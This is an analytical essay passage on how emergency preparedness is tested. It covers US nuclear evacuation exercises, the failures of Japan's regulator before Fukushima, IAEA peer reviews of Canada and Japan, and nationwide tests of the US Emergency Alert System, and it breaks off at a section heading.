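Even a long series of good grades would be limited evidence of readiness. Ten exercises take twenty years, during which the staff, scenarios and grading criteria all change. Nobody has been able to compare the grades with performance in a real nuclear evacuation either, because no accident at an American power reactor since Three Mile Island has required one. Other disasters test some of the same people and equipment, but they cannot show how well officials would respond to a release of radiation.

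FEMA can also grant relief from the two-year interval in cases of unusual hardship. Exercises that the pandemic disrupted in 2020 resumed in 2021, some of them partly online, according to FEMA's *2021 Annual Report Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program* (2022). If a hurricane or another disaster damages the area around a plant between exercises, FEMA can review whether the roads, communications and emergency services still support the plan. This review is narrower than a full exercise, but the NRC considers it when deciding whether a reactor may restart. Black-start rules have no equivalent requirement to reconsider a restoration plan after temporary damage.

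### How Shoreham's opponents used an exercise

The 1980 law allowed a company to rely on its own emergency plan if governments did not supply one. This provision mattered at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, where the Long Island Lighting Company was building a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate the area, and the county and the state refused to take part in planning. The company wrote a plan in which its own employees would do work normally done by public officials, including directing traffic.

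A separate court case gave the opponents a way to challenge the results. An NRC rule kept exercise results out of licensing hearings, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could not treat the exercises as relevant to a licence and also deny opponents a hearing about them.

The company held its exercise on 13 February 1986, without the state or the county. FEMA's regional director resigned that April in a dispute over what the agency's report should say about reasonable assurance. The state and county then used the exercise to contest the licence. They had to show that the exercise had revealed a *fundamental flaw* in the plan, not just ordinary mistakes on the day. An NRC licensing board ruled that it had, and also found that the exercise had covered too little of the emergency plan to meet the NRC's requirements.

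Opponents could examine both the design of the test and the performance, and they had a reason to look for weaknesses that the company wanted to explain away. Such a hearing is slower and more expensive than an ordinary inspection, and the opponents may care more about stopping a plant than improving its emergency plan. But they had to use arguments and evidence to persuade a board they did not control.

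In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could assume governments would do their best in a real emergency, even if they had refused to plan for one. The company held another exercise for Shoreham in 1988, and the NRC granted the plant a full-power licence in 1989. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never entered commercial operation.

The assumption about governments is reasonable as far as motives go, since officials would be very unlikely to ignore a radiation leak. But an exercise that they boycott cannot show whether they could carry out an unfamiliar plan. State and local participation remains voluntary. Federal regulations now allow a company to request help from FEMA when governments decline to prepare, although FEMA reported in 2025 that it receives at most one such request a year.

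### Announced dates and familiar scenarios

Before the best-known outside criticism of its exercises, FEMA concluded in *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (2001) that its methods had "resulted in predictable exercises, judged against checklists". Since 1991, evaluators had assessed 33 objectives. States, local governments and companies complained that this focused too much on the steps people took and too little on whether those steps protected anyone.

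FEMA proposed replacing the objectives with six broader areas, after trying the new method at four plants. Evaluators would have to describe what they saw and explain whether it was adequate. FEMA expected this to allow harder scenarios suited to each community and to give participants more freedom to solve a problem in their own way, as they would in a real accident.

FEMA proposed dropping the requirement that organisations carry out a shift change once every six years to show that they could keep working around the clock. Evaluators would inspect staffing procedures instead. FEMA said organisations were dissatisfied with the old rule because they brought in a second shift, often made up of volunteers with other responsibilities, when little of the exercise was left. That objection was fair, but checking a roster doesn't test whether the people on it would come or would understand the situation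 when they took over.

In 2003 James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, published a more serious challenge. New York State had hired his firm to review preparedness around Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. The firm concluded that the plans and exercises were designed to comply with regulations rather than to protect people from radiation. It judged the system inadequate, especially for a release larger or faster than those in the usual scenarios. Witt's team also worried that people outside the official evacuation area would leave anyway and block the roads for those in greater danger.

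The state and nearby counties withheld their yearly certifications, but FEMA found reasonable assurance in July 2003, and the NRC agreed. The agencies argued that the plans could handle a range of accidents, including fast ones, and that a terrorist attack would not fundamentally change the measures needed outside the plant. This answered the criticism that the plans covered too few causes, but it was a weaker answer to Witt's point about speed and size, because a plan may contain the right measures and still leave too little time to use them. An exercise with a slow release would not reveal that problem.

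Since 1980, the official guidance had recommended varying the scenarios and weather conditions and leaving some exercises or drills unannounced. In 2001 FEMA proposed an unannounced drill for a fast-moving accident, which could take place outside normal working hours. In 2011 the NRC went further on scenarios by requiring plant owners to include three types in each eight-year cycle: an attack on the plant, an emergency that starts at a severe level or escalates quickly, and an event with little or no release. The last is useful because staff who know that every exercise ends in a major release may learn to recommend evacuation whatever the evidence.

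The dates of the main exercises remain public. The NRC's website lists the projected date and type of each one (NRC, *Emergency Exercise Schedule*). NNSS's *FRMAC Calendar July 1 2026* (2026), a federal planning calendar, shows an exercise for Peach Bottom more than a year ahead, on 30 August 2027, that will deal with contaminated food and water. Maryland's staff held two dress rehearsals before their graded exercise in April 2026. Oregon Department of Energy's *ODOE Activates Agency Operations Center for Annual Emergency Exercise* describes a rehearsal one month before a graded exercise in March.

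Rehearsal also trains staff, which benefits public safety if they get better at their work, but a grade awarded soon afterwards is a weaker guide to their performance in an ordinary month. The NRC tries to limit the advantage of rehearsing by keeping the details of the scenario secret. If an owner rehearses the same staff on much of the same scenario, the inspectors may seek another exercise. They normally also object if the owner puts staff or equipment in place before the exercise starts. Exercises that simulate an attack can be an exception, because assembling everyone in real time might leave too little time for the rest of the scenario.

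These controls keep the scenario secret but do little to hide the timing of the exercise. Regular unannounced drills of a small part of the response, such as calling in staff at night, would address that and cost less than a full unannounced exercise. The evaluators could compare the results with those from announced exercises to see how much advance warning improves performance.

The NRC has proposed allowing *performance-based* emergency planning, which sets results to achieve and leaves more choice of method, for every type of reactor. This is part of a wider 2026 proposal that the NRC presented as a way to remove rigid requirements and speed up the deployment of new reactors. More choice of method could encourage the realistic problem-solving that FEMA wanted in 2001. It would also make the choice of scenario more important, since a plant could easily meet its target if the simulated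 accident was mild or slow.

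## Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima Daiichi accident

Japan also held nuclear drills every year, inspected its reactors and had a national regulator, but it was not ready for the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant on the north-east coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactor cores overheated and were severely damaged, and the government ordered 146,520 people to leave their homes.

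Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission (NAIIC) independent of the government and TEPCO to investigate the accident. It interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. The English summary of its findings, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), calls the accident "manmade" and blames TEPCO, the government and the regulators.

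### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, issued safety guidelines and supervised regulators such as NISA. The commission did not run plants or answer to power companies.

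NISA's staff knew less about reactors than the companies they regulated. According to NAIIC, when a new rule was coming, regulators asked the companies what they intended to do. The companies negotiated together through a lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. They feared that stricter rules would force reactors to close for upgrades and help opponents who sued over safety. The regulators feared those lawsuits too, because they had already approved the reactors as safe.

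### The height of the wave

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the tsunami a nuclear plant should be able to withstand. According to the Diet commission, NISA accepted it as a standard without examining its validity, although power companies had been improperly involved in producing it. In July a government earthquake-research body warned that a *tsunami earthquake* could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Such an earthquake raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest.

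By 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the engineers' estimate could disable the seawater cooling pumps and so damage a reactor core. They also knew that if the water reached the level of the site, the plant could lose all its electricity. TEPCO put off protective measures, and NISA knew this but gave no specific instructions. NISA also kept no records of its tsunami evaluations and published nothing about them, so outsiders could not challenge them. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident, describes how criminal investigations and trials later revealed that TEPCO's managers had deferred tsunami measures.

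TEPCO's defence rested partly on a calculation that put the chance of a tsunami higher than the plant's design allowed for at roughly one in 10,000 a year, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of a separate government inquiry. That is about 0.4% over 40 years. The engineers' society had produced the underlying analysis using a *logic tree*, which gives each competing scientific view its own branch. One branch assumed that tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, and another confined them to certain areas, so the result depends on how much weight each branch receives.

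The Diet commission called TEPCO's calculation biased. It also found that TEPCO had delayed protective measures by arguing that such methods were too uncertain to support a safety assessment. TEPCO was therefore relying on the result of a method it had rejected. NISA checked the plant against one assumed wave and did not require TEPCO to show that the plant could survive a higher one. In 2011 the water reached about 14 metres above sea level around the reactor buildings, which stood on ground at 10 metres.

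A review of earthquake safety was also unfinished. In 2006 NISA told operators to reassess their plants against a new guideline. TEPCO's interim report on one Fukushima Daiichi reactor covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other items important to safety, and its reports on the other reactors were similarly limited. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved its internal deadline to January 2016. NISA tolerated the delay, and by March 2011 TEPCO had not made any of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later suffered core damage.

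### A long loss of power

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and pumps must carry that heat away. A *station blackout* is the loss of all the alternating-current power that runs those pumps. Batteries can keep instruments and some valves working for several hours.

In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long blackout, reasoning that one was unlikely and that the reactors could withstand a short one. The Diet's investigation commission (NAIIC) found that the operators had written this justification at the regulator's request. NAIIC's English summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, attributes it to the Nuclear Safety Commission, and a notice in the English edition gives the Japanese text precedence.

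A blackout in Taiwan later showed that damaged switchboards could cut off a reactor's power even when its generators and outside supply were sound. A NISA official reassured the Nuclear Safety Commission that Japanese boiling-water reactors could cope with a blackout for at least eight hours, while power cuts in Japan usually lasted about 30 minutes. Those figures applied to ordinary grid failures, not to the time needed to replace a flooded switchboard.

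Since 1991 the Nuclear Safety Commission had left operators to choose their own measures against severe accidents. These measures covered internal causes, such as human error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators required every nuclear plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. Japan's regulator, NISA, learned of this requirement but did not tell the operators. The Diet commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

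The tsunami knocked out both the alternating-current power and the batteries for two of the three operating reactors. TEPCO's emergency manual relied on staff reading the reactors' instruments, which they could not do without power. No regulator had required TEPCO to test the manual under those conditions.

### The dispute over evacuation zones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended two emergency zones around a nuclear plant. In an accident, everyone within about 5 kilometres would leave immediately, and authorities would prepare urgent protection for people up to 30 kilometres away. Japan planned only for the area within 8 to 10 kilometres. In 2006 a group at the Nuclear Safety Commission wanted to adopt the IAEA's approach.

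That April, NISA asked for the discussion to stop because it "could cause confusion in society", according to *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*. NISA also said the government might have to provide more money. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones* reports that at a lunch in May, NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, asked the safety commissioners why they wanted to "rock a sleeping baby". Messages described in The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) suggest that NISA's repeated complaints led the commission to leave the zone unchanged.

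The Nuclear Safety Commission shared some of that reluctance. Its secretariat told the panel that the existing zone had "sufficient leeway", according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't nuclear commission failed to expand antidisaster zone in 2006*. The Diet commission found that the safety commissioners feared alarming residents after years of assurances, and thereby strengthening opposition to a plan to use plutonium fuel.

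In December 2010 the Nuclear Safety Commission took up the international standards again, and this time power companies objected. Japan Press' *Electric companies opposed stronger anti-disaster measures at nuclear plants* (2012), an article in a weekly close to the Japanese Communist Party, describes documents containing their objections. The old zone was still in force when the accident happened, so drills that followed it did not need to include towns 20 kilometres away.

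### Drills without a severe accident

The government's large nuclear drills did not include a severe accident or a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. The risk of a combined disaster became obvious in July 2007, when an earthquake off Niigata started a transformer fire at another TEPCO plant. NISA, the regulator, still considered such a combination improbable and gave only passive advice about including it in drills. NAIIC, the parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima accident, concluded that the drills became largely cosmetic as they grew.

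Participants in annual drills practised with SPEEDI, a computer system that forecast where radioactive material would spread. SPEEDI relied on a second system, which used data from the plant to estimate the release. Without these estimates, its forecasts were not reliable enough for choosing evacuation zones. Some of the people involved knew this before the accident, but nobody revised the arrangements. A drill in which the data arrive as expected can test whether officials understand the forecast, but not what they would do without one.

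The Diet commission later surveyed people who had evacuated and received 10,633 replies. Fewer than 15% of respondents said they had received any nuclear evacuation training before the accident.

### What happened in March 2011

The emergency plan relied on officials at an off-site centre near the plant to coordinate the local response and propose evacuations. The earthquake cut the centre's power, so it could not work as planned. NISA's emergency secretariat in Tokyo should have stepped in but was slow to act, and the prime minister's office began issuing evacuation orders itself. Prime Minister Naoto Kan did not fully understand that he first had to declare a nuclear emergency. He made the declaration more than two hours after TEPCO reported conditions that called for it.

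Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked. Trouble with the mobile-phone network disabled the portable monitors until 15 March, and the one monitoring vehicle had no fuel. SPEEDI did not receive the release data it needed.

On the evening of 11 March the prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave, and half an hour later the national government extended the order to 3 kilometres. Only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident by then. The government widened the zone to 10 kilometres the next morning and later to 20, so some people had to move repeatedly. About half the residents of the town of Namie temporarily fled to places with high radiation. Hospitals and nursing homes struggled to find transport and beds, and 60 patients died in March from complications related to the evacuation.

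Some of the preparation helped. Prefectural officials used earlier training when they issued the first evacuation order without instructions from Tokyo. Many town governments also told residents to leave within hours, though some towns never received the government's orders. The failures were worst where officials needed electricity, communications or data that the disaster had cut off.

### Was the regulator captured?

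*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials depend on companies for information, expect trouble if they oppose them, or come to share their view of what is reasonable.

The Diet commission argued that TEPCO faced little competition and knew more about its plants than the regulators did. TEPCO used that knowledge, the lobbying association and its close ties to the ministry to delay or weaken rules. The regulators also had a reason to agree, because admitting that an approved reactor was unsafe could be used against them in court. In the commission's view, this reversed the roles of regulator and company, and oversight collapsed.

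The power companies wrote the 1993 justification and NISA tolerated TEPCO's new deadline, and both facts are strong evidence for this view. NISA's letter about evacuation zones fits less well, because NISA's stated concerns were public anxiety and government spending. NISA may have been protecting its own past assurances as much as the companies. The commission also described TEPCO as obedient to the ministry, which complicates any claim that the company simply controlled its regulator. Promoting nuclear power was national policy, and both the company and its regulator could delay safety measures to serve that policy.

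The government inquiry gives more weight to the limits of the science. Seismologists told the inquiry that few of them had expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011 along the Japan Trench. They thought, based on four centuries of records, that earthquakes near the Fukushima coast would reach a magnitude of about 7.5 at most. They disagreed about tsunami earthquakes farther offshore. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading seismologist, argued that the records were too short to rule one out there. The government's disaster-management council, whose responsibilities extended well beyond nuclear power, nevertheless left that possibility out of its 2006 report on preparing for earthquakes.

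Scientific uncertainty therefore helps explain why officials expected too small a wave. It does much less to explain the lack of preparation for a long blackout, which can have many causes besides a tsunami. American regulators had required preparations for a total loss of power out of concern about terrorism.

Other explanations concern what organisations fail to notice. A severe accident never appeared on TEPCO's central list of business risks, because head office considered nuclear safety a matter for the department that ran the plants. The government inquiry's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* found no preparations for damage to a reactor's containment and a large release outside the site. Masaharu Kitamura, in a commentary published by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, thought the inquiries had missed something important. Drawing on research into human error and organisations, he argued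 that good recommendations fail if nobody has a clear way to carry them out. Failures to notice could explain how drills continued for years without the hardest conditions, but not the 2006 dispute, in which NISA understood the proposal and tried to stop it.

The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, added a cultural explanation. In his preface to the English edition, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as "reflexive obedience" and group loyalty. His Japanese preface instead discusses almost 50 years of one-party rule, promotion by seniority, lifetime employment and the mindset that accepted them. Scientific American called the English preface "curiously abstract", while Toshiro Kitamura, in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*, thought the "Made in Japan" label was appropriate.

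Deference may explain why officials rarely challenged their superiors or the companies in public. But Shimazaki disputed the accepted view of the earthquake risk, and members of the Nuclear Safety Commission's group proposed larger zones. A cultural trait that everyone supposedly shared cannot explain why some people raised warnings and others overruled them. The power to delay a rule and the consequences of admitting an earlier mistake explain more of that difference.

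### The 2012 reform

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The government attached it to the environment ministry, separating it from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Diet commission had also called for public records of regulators' meetings with companies and a strict "no-return rule" to stop officials from moving back to bodies that promote nuclear power. It warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

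According to the Cabinet Office, the NRA now has sole responsibility for technical decisions in an emergency, while other ministries handle equipment and the response outside the plant. Under current plans, the nuclear and natural-disaster headquarters also work together when both kinds of disaster happen at once. The evacuation guidelines now follow the approach that NISA resisted in 2006. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, people within about 5 kilometres of the plant leave before any radioactive release, and those farther out, up to about 30 kilometres, may shelter or leave in stages.

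The revised emergency law requires operators to report the results of their drills to the NRA and publish summaries. The NRA can formally order an operator to improve weak drills, but the reports are the operators' own accounts.

Moving the regulator out of the ministry removed one source of pressure, but the companies still know their plants best. The Diet commission wanted the new regulator to narrow this gap in knowledge by training specialists and exchanging staff with foreign regulators. Okuyama's chapter describes TEPCO's reform as "still only midway". Foreign experts on an IAEA mission had reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in June 2007, before the accident (IAEA, 2007). A second mission reviewed the NRA in January 2016 and covered emergency preparedness (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan*, 2016).

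## International peer review of emergency preparedness by the IAEA

The IAEA missions to Japan were *peer reviews*, in which specialists from several countries examine how another country does the work they do at home. A government has to request the review. The IAEA, part of the United Nations system, offers one peer review service for nuclear regulators and another, the Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV), for emergency plans. An EPREV team looks at everyone who would respond to a release of radiation, from ministries to local emergency services. It mostly leaves out arrangements inside nuclear plants, which a different IAEA service reviews.

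Reviewers compare the country's arrangements with an IAEA safety standard from 2015, GSR Part 7. Of its 26 requirements, 25 apply to countries. Four of these are general, such as assessing the hazards and assigning responsibilities. Fourteen concern tasks in an emergency, such as warning the public and treating casualties, and seven concern staff, plans, training and other infrastructure. The standard also requires countries to take part in international appraisals, but each government decides when to invite a team.

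### From invitation to follow-up

The IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Guidelines* (2018) describe the procedure. The government sends a request that proposes dates, scope and funding. Before the IAEA agrees to a visit, the country assesses itself in an online system, rating requirements on a six-level scale from fully met to no arrangements and no effort to make any. The IAEA uses these ratings to decide which subjects need close attention, but the visiting team does not check them. If the country seems to need practical help more than a review, the IAEA may postpone the visit.

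The IAEA and the government agree on the scope at least six months before the visit. The IAEA consults the government when it recruits the team, which normally has a leader, an IAEA coordinator and up to six reviewers. Two months before the visit, the government supplies its laws, emergency plans, exercise evaluations and reports on past emergencies.

The visit lasts 6 to 12 days, and interviews take up much of it. The guidelines say the interviews "are not interrogations" and discourage recording them because a formal setting could make officials less open. Reviewers also visit places that would be used in an emergency, such as an operations centre or a point where staff check people for contamination, where they can inspect equipment and watch activities such as training.

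Reviewers would learn more from an exercise, but the guidelines discourage holding one unless both sides have included it in the scope beforehand. Organising an exercise takes a lot of work when the host's staff are already busy with the review, and observing it properly could occupy several reviewers for much of a day.

The team's findings take three forms:

- A *recommendation* identifies an arrangement that is inconsistent with GSR Part 7.
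- A *suggestion* concerns an arrangement that only partly follows the IAEA's more detailed guides, or one that meets the requirement but could work better.
- A *good practice* is an arrangement better than those generally found elsewhere, which other countries might copy.

Reviewers discuss possible findings with officials during interviews, and the government's coordinator may sit in on the team's daily meetings. The government then comments on a draft before the team leaves. American inspectors, by contrast, keep their list of weaknesses secret from the plant's owner. The IAEA's method helps reviewers correct misunderstandings and makes officials more likely to accept the findings, but it also gives officials several chances to argue for milder wording. Once the team has presented its findings at the final meeting, neither side may add or remove any.

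The IAEA publishes the report 90 days after delivering the final version, unless the government objects in writing. The government has two months to send a plan for acting on the findings. A smaller team normally returns two to four years after the first visit, and it goes to sites only if it needs to see them to judge an improvement. The team may close a finding if the work is complete, if the finding no longer applies, or if work continues but the team is confident that the country will finish it.

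### Canada's review

In February 2017, Canada became the first G7 country to request a review. It had 18 commercial reactors in Ontario and one in New Brunswick. The review team visited from 3 to 13 June 2019 and met federal, provincial and municipal officials and staff from two nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Canada Regarding Preparedness and Response* commends a "well-developed and mature" system.

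The team made six recommendations and six suggestions, and named five good practices, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's response*. The good practices included giving out potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, beyond the zone closest to a plant. Another was New Brunswick's use of volunteer wardens to pass warnings to residents. A second government page, *International Atomic Energy Agency Emergency Preparedness Review Mission to Canada*, describes the action plan and the follow-up. The main findings and Canada's responses were:

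- **Protective actions.** The team wanted Canada to justify each measure, such as evacuation, and to balance its benefits against its harms. Canada planned to review how officials make these decisions, write more guidance and extend its national guidelines to every type of protective action.
- **Radiation monitoring.** The team recommended a detailed strategy. By 2023 Canada was developing software to help it make the best use of its monitoring resources.
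- **Radioactive waste outside the plant.** The team asked for clear responsibilities and arrangements for handling it safely. Canada planned to formalise a national working group and define who would do what.
- **The end of an emergency.** The team asked for criteria and procedures for declaring an emergency over. Canada planned an IAEA workshop and guidance on recovery, and by 2023 it had a guidance document for setting up an organisation to manage recovery.

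Under the action plan, Canada would also consider how an attack on a plant might affect the emergency response, revise the coordination between the plant and outside authorities, and hold exercises to test the new arrangements. An EPREV visit can therefore lead to tests later, although the team tests little itself.

Canada's self-assessment had already identified most of the weaknesses the team reported. This may mean Canada assessed itself honestly, which is one purpose of the process. But when a team starts from the host's list and has less than two weeks, its agreement with that list is weak evidence that the list is complete.

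The team relied on documents, site visits and interviews. It could see buildings and equipment, but much of its information about performance came from the people it was reviewing. For example, plant operators aimed to notify the authorities within 15 minutes. Interviews can show that staff know about this target, but not whether they meet it, which a graded exercise can test. The team also called an online system for compensation claims, built by insurers and operators, ready for immediate use. Only a trial with a large number of claims could show whether it would cope after an accident.

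The government made a stronger claim when the report came out. In the Government of Canada's *Intergovernmental forum concludes that Canada is well prepared to respond* (2020), the health minister, Patty Hajdu, said that "Canadians can rest assured" that robust systems were in place. The review was good evidence that Canada's arrangements largely followed international standards, but weaker evidence that they would work under pressure.

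A team returned from 26 to 30 June 2023 and closed all 12 recommendations and suggestions. The government's summary lists three possible grounds for closing a finding but does not give the number closed on each. Some may therefore have been closed before Canada had finished the work, and the monitoring software was still in development. Canada's nuclear regulator later corrected its account of the visit in a national report on radioactive waste, removing two statements because they did not appear in the follow-up team's final report (CNSC, 2024).

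### What the 2007 review of Japan found

Canada has not had a nuclear accident since its review, so nobody can check the findings against one. Japan is a harder test of peer review because the Fukushima accident came less than four years after a team examined its regulator, NISA. That review used the IAEA's service for regulators, and *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (IAEA, 2007) reports the results.

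Ten experts from nine countries carried out the review with two IAEA staff members. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led the team. Over six days they interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, who had opposed the IAEA's approach to evacuation zones a year earlier, gave the opening remarks.

The reviewers judged NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. They noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion, and suggested only that future legislation could state NISA's independence more clearly. The legal requirement did not show how officials behaved when a safety measure was expensive. Japan's parliamentary commission later concluded that NISA had not been independent in practice.

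The reviewers also had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" the power companies instead of listening to them. This seems to contradict the parliamentary commission, which found that the companies had shaped the rules. Both could be right if NISA controlled many small decisions but gave way on costly ones. A visiting team would see NISA's control over small decisions more easily, because it happens in routine inspections and paperwork.

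The reviewers found that Japan had no legal rules for severe accidents, those worse than its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered existing precautions sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. This was the weakness that later mattered most, but the team addressed it with a suggestion rather than a recommendation, asking NISA to "continue to develop" its approach. The five subjects that the team said deserved high priority included NISA's staffing plan, its management system and its relations with industry, but not severe accidents.

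Several other findings look perceptive in hindsight. The reviewers observed that accidents and faults at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan, and recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make companies learn from them. They also questioned the practice of moving staff to new jobs every two or three years. They knew companies had planned cover-ups of some past incidents, but they praised the ministry's investigation of these and recorded NISA's assurance that it had seen no sign of further cover-ups since improving its inspections.

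The reviewers therefore found serious weaknesses but gave too little weight to the most important one. One reason may be the purpose of the service, which the IAEA described as a way for regulators to learn from each other and "neither an inspection nor an audit". Lacoste's agency had received the first full review of this kind a year earlier. Such experience makes a reviewer better informed, but reviewers who expect to be reviewed themselves may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague.

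The service offered a module on emergency preparedness, but the review in Japan covered eight other areas. Comparing Japan's evacuation zones with IAEA guidance would have required no inside information, and would probably have shown that the zones were too small. TEPCO's delays over tsunami protection would have been much harder to discover.

Even a correct finding may have little effect. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 review team, said that the 2007 mission had raised a problem with inspections but that Japan had never acted on it (*IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). A follow-up mission in 2020 found that inspectors had gained the right to enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 2007 mission probably contributed little to this reform, which came after a major accident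 and the 2016 review.

The Japanese review shows that respected foreign experts can see a dangerous gap and still write a favourable report. It is only one case, so it does not show how often peer review misses or underrates a serious problem, and weaknesses are easier to rank after an accident than before it.

### How much of the world the reviews cover

The IAEA had conducted 48 EPREV missions in 43 countries by the service's twentieth anniversary, according to *Peer Review Service for Emergency Preparedness and Response Reaches 20 Year Milestone* (2019). At least 38 of those countries had therefore received only one mission in two decades, whereas American plants hold graded exercises every two years.

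Governments also influence when a follow-up takes place. Canada's came four years after the main mission, at the upper end of the recommended period. Hungary had its main mission in 2016 and its follow-up in 2022 (IAEA, 2022). In a gap that long, staff, equipment and plans can change enough to make parts of the original review out of date.

Latvia hosted a 10-day mission in 2025. The country has no nuclear power plants, but it uses radiation sources in medicine, science and industry and has a research reactor that closed in 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In a statement reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025), Latvia's climate and energy minister, Kaspars Melnis, welcomed the chance to "benchmark" the country against international practice.

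Both the Canadian and the Japanese reports warn against comparing the number of findings between countries or treating it as a measure of quality. A narrow review of a weak system could produce fewer recommendations than a broad review of a strong one. The published reports may also give too favourable a picture, because governments can withhold critical reports and governments that expect criticism may never ask for a review.

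Countries that request a review get reviewers with experience that local officials may lack. The reviewers can recognise a missing arrangement because they have had to create it in their own countries, and they can show that a measure dismissed as impractical already works elsewhere. Their experience is most useful for finding gaps in plans and unclear responsibilities, and less useful for estimating how quickly or reliably people would carry out the plans.

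### The ConvEx-3 exercises

The IAEA also organises large international exercises called ConvEx-3. The latest took place on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

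World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) reports that participants had to make decisions in real time, exchange emergency messages and coordinate their responses under an international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, reports that its staff followed the simulated accident, analysed how it developed and prepared information for other participants. An EPREV team can read a country's procedure for notifying its neighbours and ask who would use it, whereas ConvEx-3 can reveal that a message went to an old address or that two countries gave the public conflicting advice.

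The exercise covers less of each country's system, however. A distant country may practise its communications without moving ambulances or opening shelters. Participants also knew the dates and location months ahead, because the IAEA had announced them in its invitation to register, *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*. The exercises take place every three to five years, so a country that corrects a fault may wait years to test the correction with the same partners.

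A government could combine the two methods by inviting an EPREV team during a national exercise it already plans to hold. The IAEA's guidelines allow this if both sides agree in advance, and it would avoid the cost of organising an exercise just for the visitors. The reviewers would have less time for interviews, but they could compare what officials told them with what the officials did during the exercise.

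## Nationwide tests of the US Emergency Alert System

Every few years, the United States interrupts radio and television programmes across the country with a short message to test whether it can warn its population. The Emergency Alert System exists mainly so that the president can address the public in a national emergency. FEMA sends the message, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the radio, television, cable and satellite companies that must carry it. When the FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) reviewed the first nationwide test, no president had ever issued such an alert.

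By law, FEMA must test the system at least once every three years. The latest test, on 17 November 2026, took place three years and six weeks after the previous one. CNN's *This is only a test* reports that the government chose November so that the test would come after the midterm elections.

### How a message reaches a station

The older route relays the message from station to station. FEMA sends it to several dozen *primary stations*, which are radio stations with their own power supplies. Selected local stations monitor those broadcasts and repeat the message, and the remaining broadcasters and cable systems pick it up from them. The FCC estimated in 2013 that this could take about 40 seconds. The relay is meant for a catastrophe in which electricity and most communications have failed but people can still listen to car radios and battery-powered radios.

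A fault near the start of the relay affects every station further down. Suppose each station passes the message on 95% of the time, and a small station depends on one local station, which depends on one primary station. The message reaches the small station about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If the small station monitors two local stations that depend on different primary stations, its chance of receiving the message rises to 99%. If both local stations depend on the same primary station, the chance is just under 95%, because the second local station doesn't help when that primary station fails.

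The newer route uses equipment at each station to check a FEMA server over the internet for alerts written in a standard format, the *Common Alerting Protocol*. A station that loses its connection misses the message, but its neighbours can still fetch their own copies. A fault in the server or a wide internet outage, however, could affect them all. Unlike the relay, this route can also carry full text and several languages, as the Advanced Television Broadcasting Alliance told its members before the 2021 test.

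A station may receive both the internet version of an alert and a relayed copy. TV Tech's *National EAS Test Results Look Positive, But There Are Issues* explains that equipment typically checked the server once a minute. If the relayed copy arrived between checks, the station broadcast that copy with only generic text. The rules now require stations to use the internet version when it is available, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026).

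### The first test, in 2011

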